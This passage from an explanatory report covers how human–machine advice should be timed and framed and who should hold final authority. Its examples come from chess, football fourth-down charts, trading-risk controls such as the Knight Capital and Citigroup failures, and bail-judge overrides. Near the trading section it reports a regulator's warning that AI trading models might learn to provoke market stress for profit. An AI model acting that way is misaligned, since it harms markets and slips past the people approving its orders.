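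Each additional move of help raised White's average score by less than the one before. With thresholds timing the help, White averaged 0.656 with one move, 0.762 with two, 0.838 with three and 0.907 with four. The best thresholds were lower for the first moves than for the last, so a helper should step in more readily when it has several moves left.

### Why people would gain less

Human players would probably gain less than these figures suggest, because they are worse than the weakened engine at winning from a good position. Keren compared the engine with people rated 1500 to 1520 on Lichess, a free chess site. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engine averaged 0.81 and the people averaged 0.64. Across all the cases he compared, the gap was about 0.08. Subtracting that gap from the score with one well-timed move leaves about 0.63, so the gain from the move falls from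 0.19 to roughly 0.12.

That estimate is crude because no one played a game with help to produce it. The weakened engine accepted every suggested move and needed no time to read the advice. It could not get lazy or lose its rhythm, as Poulidis's players did. But a person can sometimes see the idea behind a strong move and use it again, which the engine could not do.

The rule also requires the adviser to know what the person would do without help. The value of the advice is how much better the recommended move is than the one the player would have made, which is zero if the player was about to find the right move anyway. Keren's helper could sample the weak engine's likely moves. An analyst on the sideline may have to ask the coach what he is planning, which takes time and may make the coach less willing to change his mind.

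Poor timing has also caused problems in medicine, where people have longer to decide. RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?* (2026) cites a University of Michigan study of a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool often flagged patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis, so the alert added little. RealKM also reports that some doctors delayed treatment while they waited for the tool to confirm their suspicions.

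### The best move for a player who never errs

Keren's stopping rule timed the advice by its effect on the final result, but the advice was always the strong engine's top-rated move. An engine rates moves as if strong play will follow, so its top move can be wrong for a weaker player who has to continue, as happened with the expert manager in the simulated teams.

Suppose a move is worth 0.70 to a player who finds every right follow-up, but only 0.30 to one who misses any. A player with an even chance of finding them all will average 0.50. A simpler move is worth 0.60 with the right follow-up and 0.40 without it. The same player would find that follow-up nine times in ten and average 0.58. The engine ranks the first move higher, at 0.70 against 0.60, but this player should choose the second.

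Engines often choose moves of the first kind. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* found that they keep positions tense throughout the game, while people tend to simplify. The paper suggests that people may do this partly to limit the number of moves they have to consider and so keep playing accurately. If so, a player who follows an engine's advice to keep the tension may be giving up a sensible habit, and may do worse even when the move is right by the engine's standards.

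Win-probability models in football are less prone to this problem because analysts fit them to games played by real teams. Their estimate of a team's chances after a successful fourth down already includes the mistakes teams later make. That estimate is for an average team, however, and an unusually weak one might be better off with a different choice.

### Advice for the player who has to continue

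Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, turned this idea into a rule. They define two quantities for a particular player, where s is the position and a is a possible move:

V(s) = the player's expected result from s when choosing every move alone

Q(s, a) = the player's expected result after playing a in s and then choosing every later move alone

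Gain(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The adviser recommends the move with the highest Q, and if it can step in only once, it should do so where its advice would most improve the player's expected result. An engine instead recommends the move with the highest expected result for a near-perfect player. In the example above, Q is 0.50 for the engine's choice and 0.58 for the simpler move. If the player could expect 0.52 without help, recommending the simpler move would gain 0.06, while recommending the engine's move would lose 0.02 and so be worse than saying nothing.

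Nobody knows V or Q for a real person, so the researchers estimated them with a neural network. They trained it on 256 million positions from online blitz games to predict which move a player of a given rating would choose and how the game would end. For any position, they could then find the available move with the best predicted result for a player of that strength.

The first test of the rule used simulated players at five ratings, with interventions at 100,000 random positions for each rating. The value-aware move produced better results than Stockfish's at every rating. The advantage was a little over two percentage points for players rated 800, but only about 0.3 points at 2400. Strong players are better at following up Stockfish's moves, so they lose less when given those moves instead of value-aware ones.

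Value-aware advice lost its lead when the adviser stepped in more often. It stayed ahead until the adviser was choosing about half of the moves for simulated players rated 800, but only about one move in twenty for those rated 2400. Beyond those points, Stockfish's choices worked better. The formula for Q assumes that the player will get no more help, which becomes less accurate the more often help arrives. Stockfish assumes strong play, which is nearly true if the engine is going to make most of the later moves.

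A designer should settle how often the machine will advise before deciding what it should recommend. A player who gets advice once a game needs a move he can follow up himself, while one who can consult the engine on every move can take its first choice, provided he keeps consulting it.

### Twenty players and 600 games

Narayanan and colleagues then tried the rule on 20 members of local chess clubs, rated between 800 and 2400. Each played 30 games from given positions. Ten games began just after the value-aware move, ten just after Stockfish's move, and ten just after the move a person had played in the original game. The participants had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, and played against the neural network set to an appropriate rating.

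Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the value-aware move than after either of the others. In the lowest group, rated 800 to 1600, the differences exceeded 35 percentage points. Players rated 2000 to 2400 did no better after the value-aware move than after Stockfish's.

The size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions that favoured their method. They used only positions where their model predicted that the value-aware move would beat both Stockfish's move and the player's likely choice by at least 20 points. They did this because they expected a difference of only 0.3 to 2.5 points in random positions, which would have taken tens of thousands of games to detect.

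Even so, the model was wrong about these positions for the strongest players. It had predicted an advantage of at least 20 points over Stockfish's move for them too, but there was none. Positions chosen for an extreme prediction will include many where the prediction was a mistake. The researchers also point out that strong players are harder to imitate. A model that underestimates a master will recommend simple moves when the master could have handled better ones.

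The players also could not reject the advice, because the recommended move was already on the board when their game began. They spent no time considering it or deciding whether to trust it. The experiment shows that some moves leave people with easier games, but not whether people would accept those moves as advice. A player who later checked the game with an engine might find that the adviser had recommended the second- or third-best move, and stop following its advice. Narayanan and colleagues mention other research, including work by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, on recommendations that still work when people follow only some of them.

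The choice of opponent may also have helped the method. The neural network that picked the value-aware moves had learned from games between people, so its predictions included the mistakes that opponents tend to make, and the participants played against that same network. Some of the recommended moves may have worked because this opponent was likely to respond badly to them, and a stronger or different opponent might have punished them. Someone preparing advice for a real match would need a model of both players.

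The model also did not account for the clock, although a position that is manageable with five minutes left may be hopeless with 20 seconds. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) describes a system that could fill this gap. It predicts the player's next move, how long they will think about it and how the game will end, based on the position, recent moves, the player's rating and the time remaining. With predictions like these, an adviser could recommend the sharper move early in the game and the simpler one when time is short.

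Keren's method would work well with the value-aware rule, because it chooses when to give advice and the rule chooses which move to suggest. Narayanan and colleagues leave timing as an open problem. In their single-move tests, they gave advice at positions they had already selected, so an adviser using their rule during a live game would still need something like Keren's comparison between the gain from advising now and the gain from waiting.

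### Narrowing the choice

An adviser can also rule out most of the options and let the player choose among the rest. In hand-and-brain chess, one partner, the brain, names only a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other, the hand, chooses which move to make with it. When the AI is the brain, the person may have five moves to consider instead of thirty.

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, 21 players chose on every turn whether to be the hand or the brain. Their partner was Maia, the network trained on human games. It played at a rating of 1500, but the players did not know its strength. They chose the two roles about equally often, the hand for 609 moves and the brain for 558.

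In interviews, several players said they had let the AI pick the piece when they faced too many options. One did so to save time, which he called "probably my greatest weakness". But another player in a hurry picked the piece himself and let the AI make a quick move with it. Others found that a partial hint gave them more to think about. One kept wondering why the AI had chosen a particular piece, and another began to second-guess himself after the AI chose. Advice that names a specific move at least makes clear which move the AI recommends.

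These remarks are suggestive at most, because the study had no games without the AI and did not compare narrowing the choice with naming the move. Players made worse moves on turns when they had just switched roles, losing an average of 0.79 pawns by Stockfish's evaluation, compared with 0.60 when they kept the same role. Switching may have distracted them, or they may have switched when they were already in difficulty. Either way, the figure does not show whether narrowing the choice helped.

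Players looked more widely over the board before they switched, and a program that combined eye movements with information about the game predicted switches somewhat better than chance. An adviser might eventually use such signs to detect when someone is stuck, but the predictions are not yet good enough to rely on.

An adviser that narrows the player's choices may rule out the best move. The 21 players had ratings from 400 to 2200, so the strongest were accepting limits from a much weaker partner. When they played the hand, they could not choose a different piece even if they saw a better move. An adviser could avoid this by suggesting two or three moves and leaving the others available, but the player would then have more to compare before the clock ran out.

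### Which form to use

The table shows which form of advice suits each situation. The evidence for most rows comes from chess. "Strong" describes an adviser that is much better than the user at this kind of decision.

| Clock | User | Adviser | Form of advice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Anyone who can carry out the advice | Strong and very reliable | Name the move | Recommendation by Poulidis and colleagues |
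| Minutes | Expert | Reliable at spotting critical moments | Flag the moment | Experiment with about 300 players |
| Minutes | Novice | Strong and very reliable | Name the move | Same experiment |
| Minutes for the rest of the game, with little or no further help | Chess player rated below about 2000 | Strong, with a good model of how such players continue | Name the move that the player can follow up best | Simulations and 600 games by Narayanan and colleagues, from selected positions |
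| Short, with many options | Able to choose well among a few | Unlikely to rule out the best option | Narrow the choice | Interviews with 21 players |
| Any | About to choose well without help | Has only one or two chances to speak | Stay silent and save the advice | Simulations by Keren |
| Any | Better informed than the adviser on this decision | Unreliable here, or nearly indifferent between the options | Stay silent, or say that the choice is close | Reasoning from the fourth-down studies |

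## Fixing who has the last word before the clock starts

Deciding what happens when the person disagrees with the machine's advice is separate from deciding what advice to show. Whoever sets up the system can give the person the last word, let the machine act alone, or set limits that neither can exceed. If nobody decides this beforehand, the person has to work out what they are allowed to do while time is running out.

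Trading firms have detailed answers to this problem, because a bad order can cost them millions of dollars within minutes. Regulators have also investigated some of their worst failures almost minute by minute.

### From signal to trade

A trade often starts with a signal that a price will rise or fall. If a trader decides to act on it, they enter an order, and software checks the order against the firm's limits. An order that breaks a limit triggers either a hard block, which the trader cannot override, or a soft warning, which the trader can dismiss. An order that gets through, the "parent order", goes to an execution algorithm. The algorithm splits it into many small "child orders" and sends them to exchanges over minutes or hours, so that a large trade does not move the price all at once.

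| Step | What a person can do | Time to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal arrives | Act on it or ignore it | Seconds to hours |
| Trader enters the order | Correct it or drop it | Until the trader sends it |
| Software checks the limits | Dismiss a soft warning or cancel the order, but not pass a hard block | Until the trader clicks |
| Algorithm executes the order | Pause or cancel whatever has not yet traded | Minutes to hours for the whole order, far less than a second for each piece |
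| Staff watch positions and alerts | Stop the algorithm, or release orders it has suspended | As long as the order runs |

Intervening costs more at each step. Correcting an amount before sending the order costs nothing, but cancelling an order after ten minutes does not undo the trades it has already made. Some firms let an algorithm act on the signals without a trader, and people only choose its settings, watch the results and stop it if necessary.

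### Professionals who held their losers

Many investors sell winning shares too soon and keep losing shares too long, which economists call the disposition effect. Liaudinskas (2019), in *Human vs. Machine*, looked for it among professional day traders on the Nasdaq exchange in Copenhagen in 2016 and 2017. The exchange makes its members register each account as human or algorithmic, so the records show which kind of trader made each trade.

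The human traders had a substantial disposition effect and the algorithms had almost none. Liaudinskas also calculated what would have happened if each trader had stopped trading at some point in the day and held their positions for the next eight trading hours. The humans' positions would have lost €435 on average, while the algorithms' would have gained €259. An advantage in speed cannot explain this difference, because it builds up over eight hours. The humans would have done better if they had sold all their losing positions just before they stopped.

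*When Machines Beat Bias*, a later summary of the research on Norges Bank's staff blog, adds that the human traders' disposition effect was stronger on cold mornings. The weather made no measurable difference to the algorithms. A few algorithms sold winners faster than losers, but they were following a profitable strategy.

The study compares human traders with algorithms, not the same traders with and without a machine. Liaudinskas chose humans and algorithms that traded about equally often and in similar amounts, but their strategies and information may still have differed. Nobody in the data was overriding an algorithm's advice, so the study cannot show what happens when someone does.

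The study does support deciding some things in advance. People wrote the algorithms, but not while watching a price fall. Liaudinskas suggests that this gave them time to think and committed them to rules they might have abandoned in the moment. That argument is weaker for systems that learn their own rules from data. The algorithms in the study mainly followed fixed rules, and Norges Bank warns that future ones could pick up biases from their training.

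### What a right to intervene costs

People may refuse to use an algorithm they cannot overrule. Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, tested this with 409 people, most of them students at the University of Pisa, who traded three imaginary shares. They traded for one week alone and one week with an algorithm, in either order, then chose whether to use the algorithm in the third week.

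Prices changed every eight hours. Each share was in either a good state, with a 70% chance of rising, or a bad state, with a 30% chance. A share had an 80% chance of staying in the same state from one price change to the next. A share that had just risen was therefore more likely to be in the good state, so the best simple rule was to hold shares that had risen and sell those that had fallen, which is the opposite of the disposition effect.

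Some participants had an active algorithm that followed the best strategy, while others had a passive one that blocked all trading. The algorithm took over every second round, and only some participants could override it. The researchers scored trading from −1, for always doing the opposite of the best strategy, to 1, for always following it.

| Algorithm | Right to override | Score in the first week | Chose the algorithm for the third week |
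|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.02 | – |
| Active | No | 0.55 | 39.6% |
| Active | Yes | 0.32 | 43.4% |
| Passive | No | 0.13 | 27.4% |
| Passive | Yes | 0.17 | 37.0% |

Participants who could override the active algorithm rejected 21.9% of its decisions. This hurt their performance because each decision had only two options, so rejecting the better one meant choosing the worse one. They still traded much better than people with no algorithm.

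Letting people override the algorithms made both more popular, mainly among those who had used the algorithm recently, in the second week. In that group, 50% chose the active algorithm when they could override it, compared with 41% when they could not.

Gaudeul and Giannetti recommend offering the right to override, since it increases adoption and the algorithm still helps. Their own figures point the other way for the active algorithm. The average score across everyone offered it depends on how many people use it and how well they trade with it:

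Average score = (share who use it × score with it) + (share who don't × score alone)

Without the right to override, this gives 0.396 × 0.55 + 0.604 × 0.02, or about 0.23. With it, the result is only about 0.15, and adoption would have had to rise to about 70% to make up the difference. For the passive algorithm, the right to override was worth offering because it raised adoption by almost ten points without reducing performance. These calculations assume that people who chose an algorithm in the third week would trade as well with it as those who had no choice in the first week.

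An employer who can require staff to use the algorithm doesn't need to make it popular. Otherwise, the employer should find out how much adoption would increase if staff could override it. In the exit survey, 40% of those who turned the algorithm down said they liked to keep control.

Participants also judged the algorithm by results that depended mostly on luck. Even the best strategy was right only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing. Yet 46% of those who had done worst on their own chose an algorithm, compared with 31% of those who had done best.

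The experiment probably overstates the harm that overrides would do in a real market. The algorithm had an accurate model of how prices behaved, and the participants had no information that it lacked, so they had almost no chance of improving on it. They also had hours to decide. The results show that people want a right to intervene even when it makes them worse off, but not how they would use it with 30 seconds left.

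### What people add to an electronic market

The pandemic forced the New York Stock Exchange to close its trading floor for several months in 2020, leaving only electronic trading. Until then, floor brokers had traded for clients in person, alongside market makers who stood ready to buy and sell. According to Money (2023), researchers found that pricing errors became 2% to 6% more frequent while the floor was closed. The gap between buying and selling prices, a cost to anyone who trades, grew by 11% compared with the same shares on other exchanges.

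Comparing the same share on different exchanges is a good way to separate the effect of the closure from that of the pandemic, since bad news about a company affects its price everywhere. But the result concerns the loss of quality across the whole market when the floor traders left, and that market was already largely electronic. It does not show that any trader made better decisions than an algorithm, and it provides little evidence of what traders would have achieved by overruling individual orders.

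In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues studied individual traders in a laboratory. Their 137 participants, in groups of about eight, traded a share that paid an average of 50 cents after each of 15 periods and then became worthless. Everyone could calculate that the share was worth $7.50 at the start and 50 cents less after each period, but in markets like this people often bid the price far above that value.

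In 13 of the 17 sessions, participants could trade by hand and launch simple trading robots. A robot either posted offers at prices its owner had chosen or waited for someone else to post a good one. Participants who used robots earned no more on average than those who did not. Earnings were higher for people who launched more robots but lower for people who left a larger share of their orders to the robots, so the people who did best used robots and kept trading by hand.

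This may be because combining robots with manual trading works well, or because skilled traders are better at both. The researchers raise the second possibility, and the experiment cannot rule it out because participants chose how much to use the robots. The payouts on the shares also fixed the total each group could earn, so one trader's gain was another's loss. If everyone had combined robots with manual trading, average earnings would not have changed.

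In some sessions of the experiment, people could stop a robot whenever they liked, and in others it ran until the end of the period. Prices strayed from the share's true value about as much either way. There were only three to seven sessions of each type, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

In the most direct test of this question, traders would receive a recommendation, have seconds to respond, and be randomly given or denied the right to reject it. None of this evidence comes from such an experiment, but the two best-documented failures show what can go wrong when a firm relies on people to step in.

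### Knight Capital: nobody stopped the machine

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million because of a program it could not bring under control for 45 minutes. The US securities regulator, the SEC, describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had installed new software for sending customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of its eight servers, which still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old program on, so orders with that setting started the old program when they reached the eighth server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that detected when an order was complete, so the old program kept sending orders to exchanges for customers' orders that it had already filled.

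Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty program. They led to 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, and left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

Knight's staff could have noticed the problem before the market opened, when the firm's systems sent them 97 emails that named the old program. But nobody had set these emails up as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Just after the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not display the limit and could not stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second, so only an automatic control could have enforced the limit.

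The staff then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started the old program there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for such an emergency and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight settled for $12 million, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

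Staff at Knight could see that something was wrong, but they had not agreed beforehand what would justify disconnecting. Switching off a broker's order system in the middle of the day is a serious step, and people who don't yet understand a fault may reasonably hope to fix it first. A rule such as "disconnect if this account passes its limit, and find out why afterwards" would have spared them that decision.

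### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

Citigroup's failure ten years later began on the morning of 2 May 2022, when a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

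The trader did check the total, but the field that should have shown it had no price data and used a price of −1. It displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel everything or dismiss all the soft warnings with a single click, and chose to dismiss them. A last box showed the total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm.

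| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Basket as entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader's confirmation | $196 billion |
| Rejected on arrival because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically once trading had begun | $163 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, and the execution algorithm was set to spread the remaining sales over the day. But $1.4 billion of sales in under 14 minutes coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad European share index. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

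The teams responsible for catching such mistakes missed this one. The usual monitoring desk was on leave, and the team covering for it was busy answering clients' questions about why the market had fallen and did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team, whose system filtered out most of its alerts, sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had noticed a strange figure on a risk screen at 09:07, traced it to the order, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts.

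The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The London desk had a hard block of $2 billion on each order within a basket, but a basket of hundreds of orders could total almost any amount and still pass. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion limit on the whole basket and cut the limit on each order to $250 million.

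*The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the warning box may have trained traders to dismiss warnings without reading them. That is plausible, but better design might not have been enough, since the trader also accepted a short final confirmation showing a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

### When to block, warn or stop

A hard block prevents mistakes but also holds up some good orders. A soft warning lets good orders through, along with any mistakes that the trader fails to notice. Let e be the share of flagged orders that are mistakes, m the share of those mistakes that the trader would send anyway, L the loss from a mistake, and D the cost of holding up a good order. If traders never cancel a good order because of a warning, a hard block is better when:

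e × m × L > (1 − e) × D

Suppose a firm sets a limit that only enormous orders reach, and one in 100 of the orders it flags is a mistake. Suppose also that traders miss half of these mistakes despite a soft warning, that each missed mistake costs $48 million, as Citigroup's did, and that holding up a good order costs $50,000. A soft warning then costs an average of $240,000 per flagged order and a hard block costs $49,500, so the firm should use the hard block.

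Among orders only slightly larger than usual, one in 1,000 might be a mistake, and each mistake might lose $100,000. A soft warning would cost an average of $50 per flagged order, while a hard block would cost almost $50,000, so the firm should warn the trader and let the order through.

The value of m rises when traders have less time to read warnings and when most warnings turn out to be false. A firm that adds a soft warning after every incident can therefore make its existing warnings less effective. If traders dismiss nearly all warnings, a soft warning offers little more protection than no limit.

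A hard block need not be final. At Citigroup it was a limit that no individual trader could override, so someone else could be allowed to lift it. Letting a second person lift the block lowers D and gives the decision to someone who did not enter the order and is less likely to repeat the mistake. This works only if that person can answer in time.

Blocks and warnings deal with mistakes that someone foresaw. For anything else, a firm needs a way to stop a system that is already running, and the damage then depends on how long people take to use it:

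Damage = damage per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares per minute. The trader took roughly ten minutes to notice and another three and a half to find the order and cancel it. If the trader had been able to cancel everything at 09:07 and investigate afterwards, the sales might have been about $350 million lower. The European trading rules that the FCA summarises require firms to have such a "kill" function, which cancels all unexecuted orders at once.

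At Knight, a stop button would have helped only if staff had agreed on when to press it. A firm can leave that decision to a person if the damage builds slowly enough for someone to notice and think. If the damage grows by millions of dollars a second, the stop has to be automatic, and people have to decide in advance where to set the trigger.

Triggers can also go out of date. Citigroup's execution system suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. The FCA concluded that the old setting would have suspended more of the orders. Setting a review date whenever a limit is relaxed in an emergency would help prevent this.

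Deciding in advance who has the last word is harder when AI systems choose their own actions, and regulators have started to address this. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. A person who approved such a model's orders one at a time could easily miss this, because each order might look normal.

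In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, listed AI agents acting without human validation and approval among the risks for its members. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to restrict what the agents can do. Citigroup's experience is a reason to take the restrictions at least as seriously as the human check, since a person had to approve that order twice and did so both times.

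### The chart agreed before the game

College football teams also make some decisions in advance. CBS Sports' *No punt intended* describes "the book", a binder of colour-coded charts that a company called Championship Analytics supplies to 104 of the 136 teams in the top division. A staff member carries it along the sideline, and on fourth down the coach can ask for its recommendation for the score, distance and field position. Green means go for it, and red means kick.

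With the book, the slow part of the work happens before the game, as it does when a trading firm sets its limits in advance. Unlike with a hard block, the coach is free to ignore the book, and coaches differ widely in how they use that freedom.

Kalen DeBoer of Alabama rarely departs from the book and says that a coach who uses it has to commit to it. He still allows for weather, wind and the players available. Sam Pittman of Arkansas relied heavily on the book in 2022, then went back to his own feel for the game. He told the assistant who holds it, "don't tell me unless I ask." Eli Drinkwitz of Missouri doesn't rely on analytics at all, because he believes he is paid to make the decisions himself.

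Pittman's team converted only 45% of its fourth-down attempts in 2022 and has converted more than 60% every year since. This does not show that his judgment is better than the book's, because a coach who goes for it only when the distance is short will succeed more often and may still be giving up good chances. His instruction to the assistant also means he hears the recommendation only when he already has doubts, so he does not hear it when he is confident but wrong.

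Single games are even weaker evidence. Auburn led Baylor 31–24 when the book recommended a field goal. The coach, Hugh Freeze, went for it instead because his team had been running the ball well, and Auburn scored a touchdown and won. In the same week, Brian Kelly of Louisiana State consulted the book with 15 seconds left in the first half, went for it, and lost the ball. He later said he should have kicked, because the analytics also had to account for the time left and how many more chances his team would get. In the fourth quarter of that game, he had punted when the book recommended going for it.

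Coaches have come to follow the book more closely over the years. Teams in the division went for it on 20.0% of fourth downs in 2016 and 25.4% in 2024. The book's creator, Michael McRoberts, says that the analytics have changed little from year to year since 2013, so the coaches must have changed more than the advice. They still hesitate most three or four yards from the goal line, where the book often recommends an attempt that is more likely to fail than succeed.

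A hard block would make little sense on fourth down. One wrong choice usually lowers a team's chance of winning by a few percentage points, and nobody could lift a block in the seconds before the play. The coach may also see something that the chart leaves out and that changes the break-even chance of success. But if he decides on the spot whether a strong wind or an injured quarterback justifies an exception, he is making the kind of hurried judgment the chart was supposed to replace. He and his analysts could list the exceptions during the week, decide how far each should shift the recommendation, and follow the chart whenever none applies.

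## Overriding in the moment and scoring the overrides

No list of exceptions covers everything, so a coach, player or trader will eventually have to decide on the spot whether to reject a recommendation. They should reject it only when they are more likely than the machine to be right in that case, which normally means having relevant information that the machine lacks.

### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a certain professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, nobody sensible would stick with the formula. The news justifies an override because it is certain, the formula does not include it, and it almost rules out a trip to the cinema. A coach whose kicker limps off just before a field goal is in the same position if the chart assumes a healthy kicker.

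Most reasons for overriding are weaker. Someone might notice that the professor looked tired at lunch. The formula doesn't include that either, but tired professors may go to the cinema almost as often as others. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed studies in which clinicians saw a formula's prediction and could depart from it. The clinicians made too many exceptions, and would have been right more often if they had always followed the formula.

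Even a reason that carries real information may not be strong enough. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 decisions, each between two options. A coach gets a bad feeling about 12 of its 20 wrong recommendations and 16 of its 80 right ones. The feeling is three times as common when the model is wrong (60% against 20%). But he has it 28 times in all, and the model is right on 16 of those occasions, so acting on it every time would cost him four correct decisions. With two options, a reason justifies an override only if:

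(chance of the reason arising when the machine is wrong) / (chance of it arising when the machine is right) > (machine's right answers) / (machine's wrong answers)

To justify overruling a model that is right 80% of the time, a reason has to occur more than four times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right. If the model is right 98% of the time, the reason has to occur more than 49 times as often. A good hunch might meet the first standard, but the second requires evidence almost as decisive as a broken leg.

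### What 100 overrides can cost

Suppose a machine is right in 800 of 1,000 decisions, and a person overrides it in 100 of them. The machine had 60 of those 100 right, and the person gets 30 right. The total falls to 800 − 60 + 30 = 770, so accuracy drops from 80% to 77%. In general:

Change in accuracy = share of decisions overridden × (person's accuracy on them − machine's accuracy on them)

Here that is 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.60), or −0.03. Comparing the person-machine team with the machine alone would also show the three-point loss, but not where it came from.

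This person had some sense of when to doubt the machine, which was right on 60% of the decisions they overrode, compared with 82% of the rest. They were also good at finding alternatives, choosing the right answer in 30 of the 40 cases where the machine was wrong. But if each decision has one right answer, even getting all 40 right would have left them short of the machine's 60, because they had rejected the right answer in those 60 cases. Someone who finds the right answer in three-quarters of the cases where the machine is wrong gains by overriding only where the machine is right less than about 43% of the time.

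### Why one season proves little

An owner might want to know whether a coach's overrides are any good. Consider only contested decisions, where the coach and the model disagree and one of them is right. A coach who is right in 50% of these adds nothing, while one who is right in 60% is worth listening to. To tell them apart with the usual statistical standards, the owner needs this many contested decisions:

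n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A coach who overrides the model ten times a season would need more than 19 seasons to collect enough decisions. After two seasons and 20 overrides, a coach who was only guessing would have a 25% chance of getting 12 or more right, and a coach with a true rate of 60% would have a 24% chance of getting no more than ten right. A bigger advantage would take fewer decisions to detect, about 29 if the coach were right 75% of the time.

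We can therefore learn almost nothing about a person from one famous override, such as Hugh Freeze's touchdown against Baylor. The calculation also assumes that someone can tell whether an override was right. That is much harder in football than in chess, so a football team would need even more cases. Pooling several coaches' records would supply them sooner, but the result would then apply to the group rather than to any one coach.

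### Bail judges and their overrides

The best field evidence on overrides pools many people's decisions in this way. It comes from slower settings than live sport or timed chess, so it shows how good people's reasons for overriding are when they have more time to think.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large American city from 2016 to 2020. These judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial, and by law may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. An algorithm estimated that risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

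Scoring these overrides is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. However, the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone at or below a given risk score. The researchers could therefore see how such defendants behave when free. They extrapolated from these cases to estimate how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise, a judge who disagreed with the algorithm only about how many people to release might have looked better or worse at predicting misconduct.

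About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. Releasing everyone would have lowered that rate to an estimated 14.7%, which means the judges tended to detain the wrong people.

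The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify them, because the average judge had only about 110 overrides, which made the estimates for individual judges too noisy. So they compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with all the others.

The better and weaker judges had similar experience, overrode the algorithm about equally often, and used the information it had in much the same way. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither was a strong sign of future misconduct. They gave too little weight to warnings in the case report that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to the community. In a survey, they placed far more importance on demographic factors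 such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

The weaker judges also overreacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. After they heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A coach who stops trusting the chart because last week's fourth-down attempt failed is making a similar mistake, because a vivid, recent failure is usually no guide to the next attempt.

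These comparisons are suggestive, since the researchers looked at many possible differences and did not assign them by experiment. But the gap in performance was more than luck. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. Judges with a career in the police were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and no other background characteristic predicted performance.

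### Merchants who knew the suppliers

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha scored overrides more directly, because they could decide at random which ones took effect. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes their experiment at an American car-parts retailer. An algorithm recommended dropping products that sold too poorly to justify their shelf space. The company's buyers, who choose what its stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations.

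Over 12 months and across more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others. The stores that followed them were 5.77% less profitable. But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profits by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because most of the products were older.

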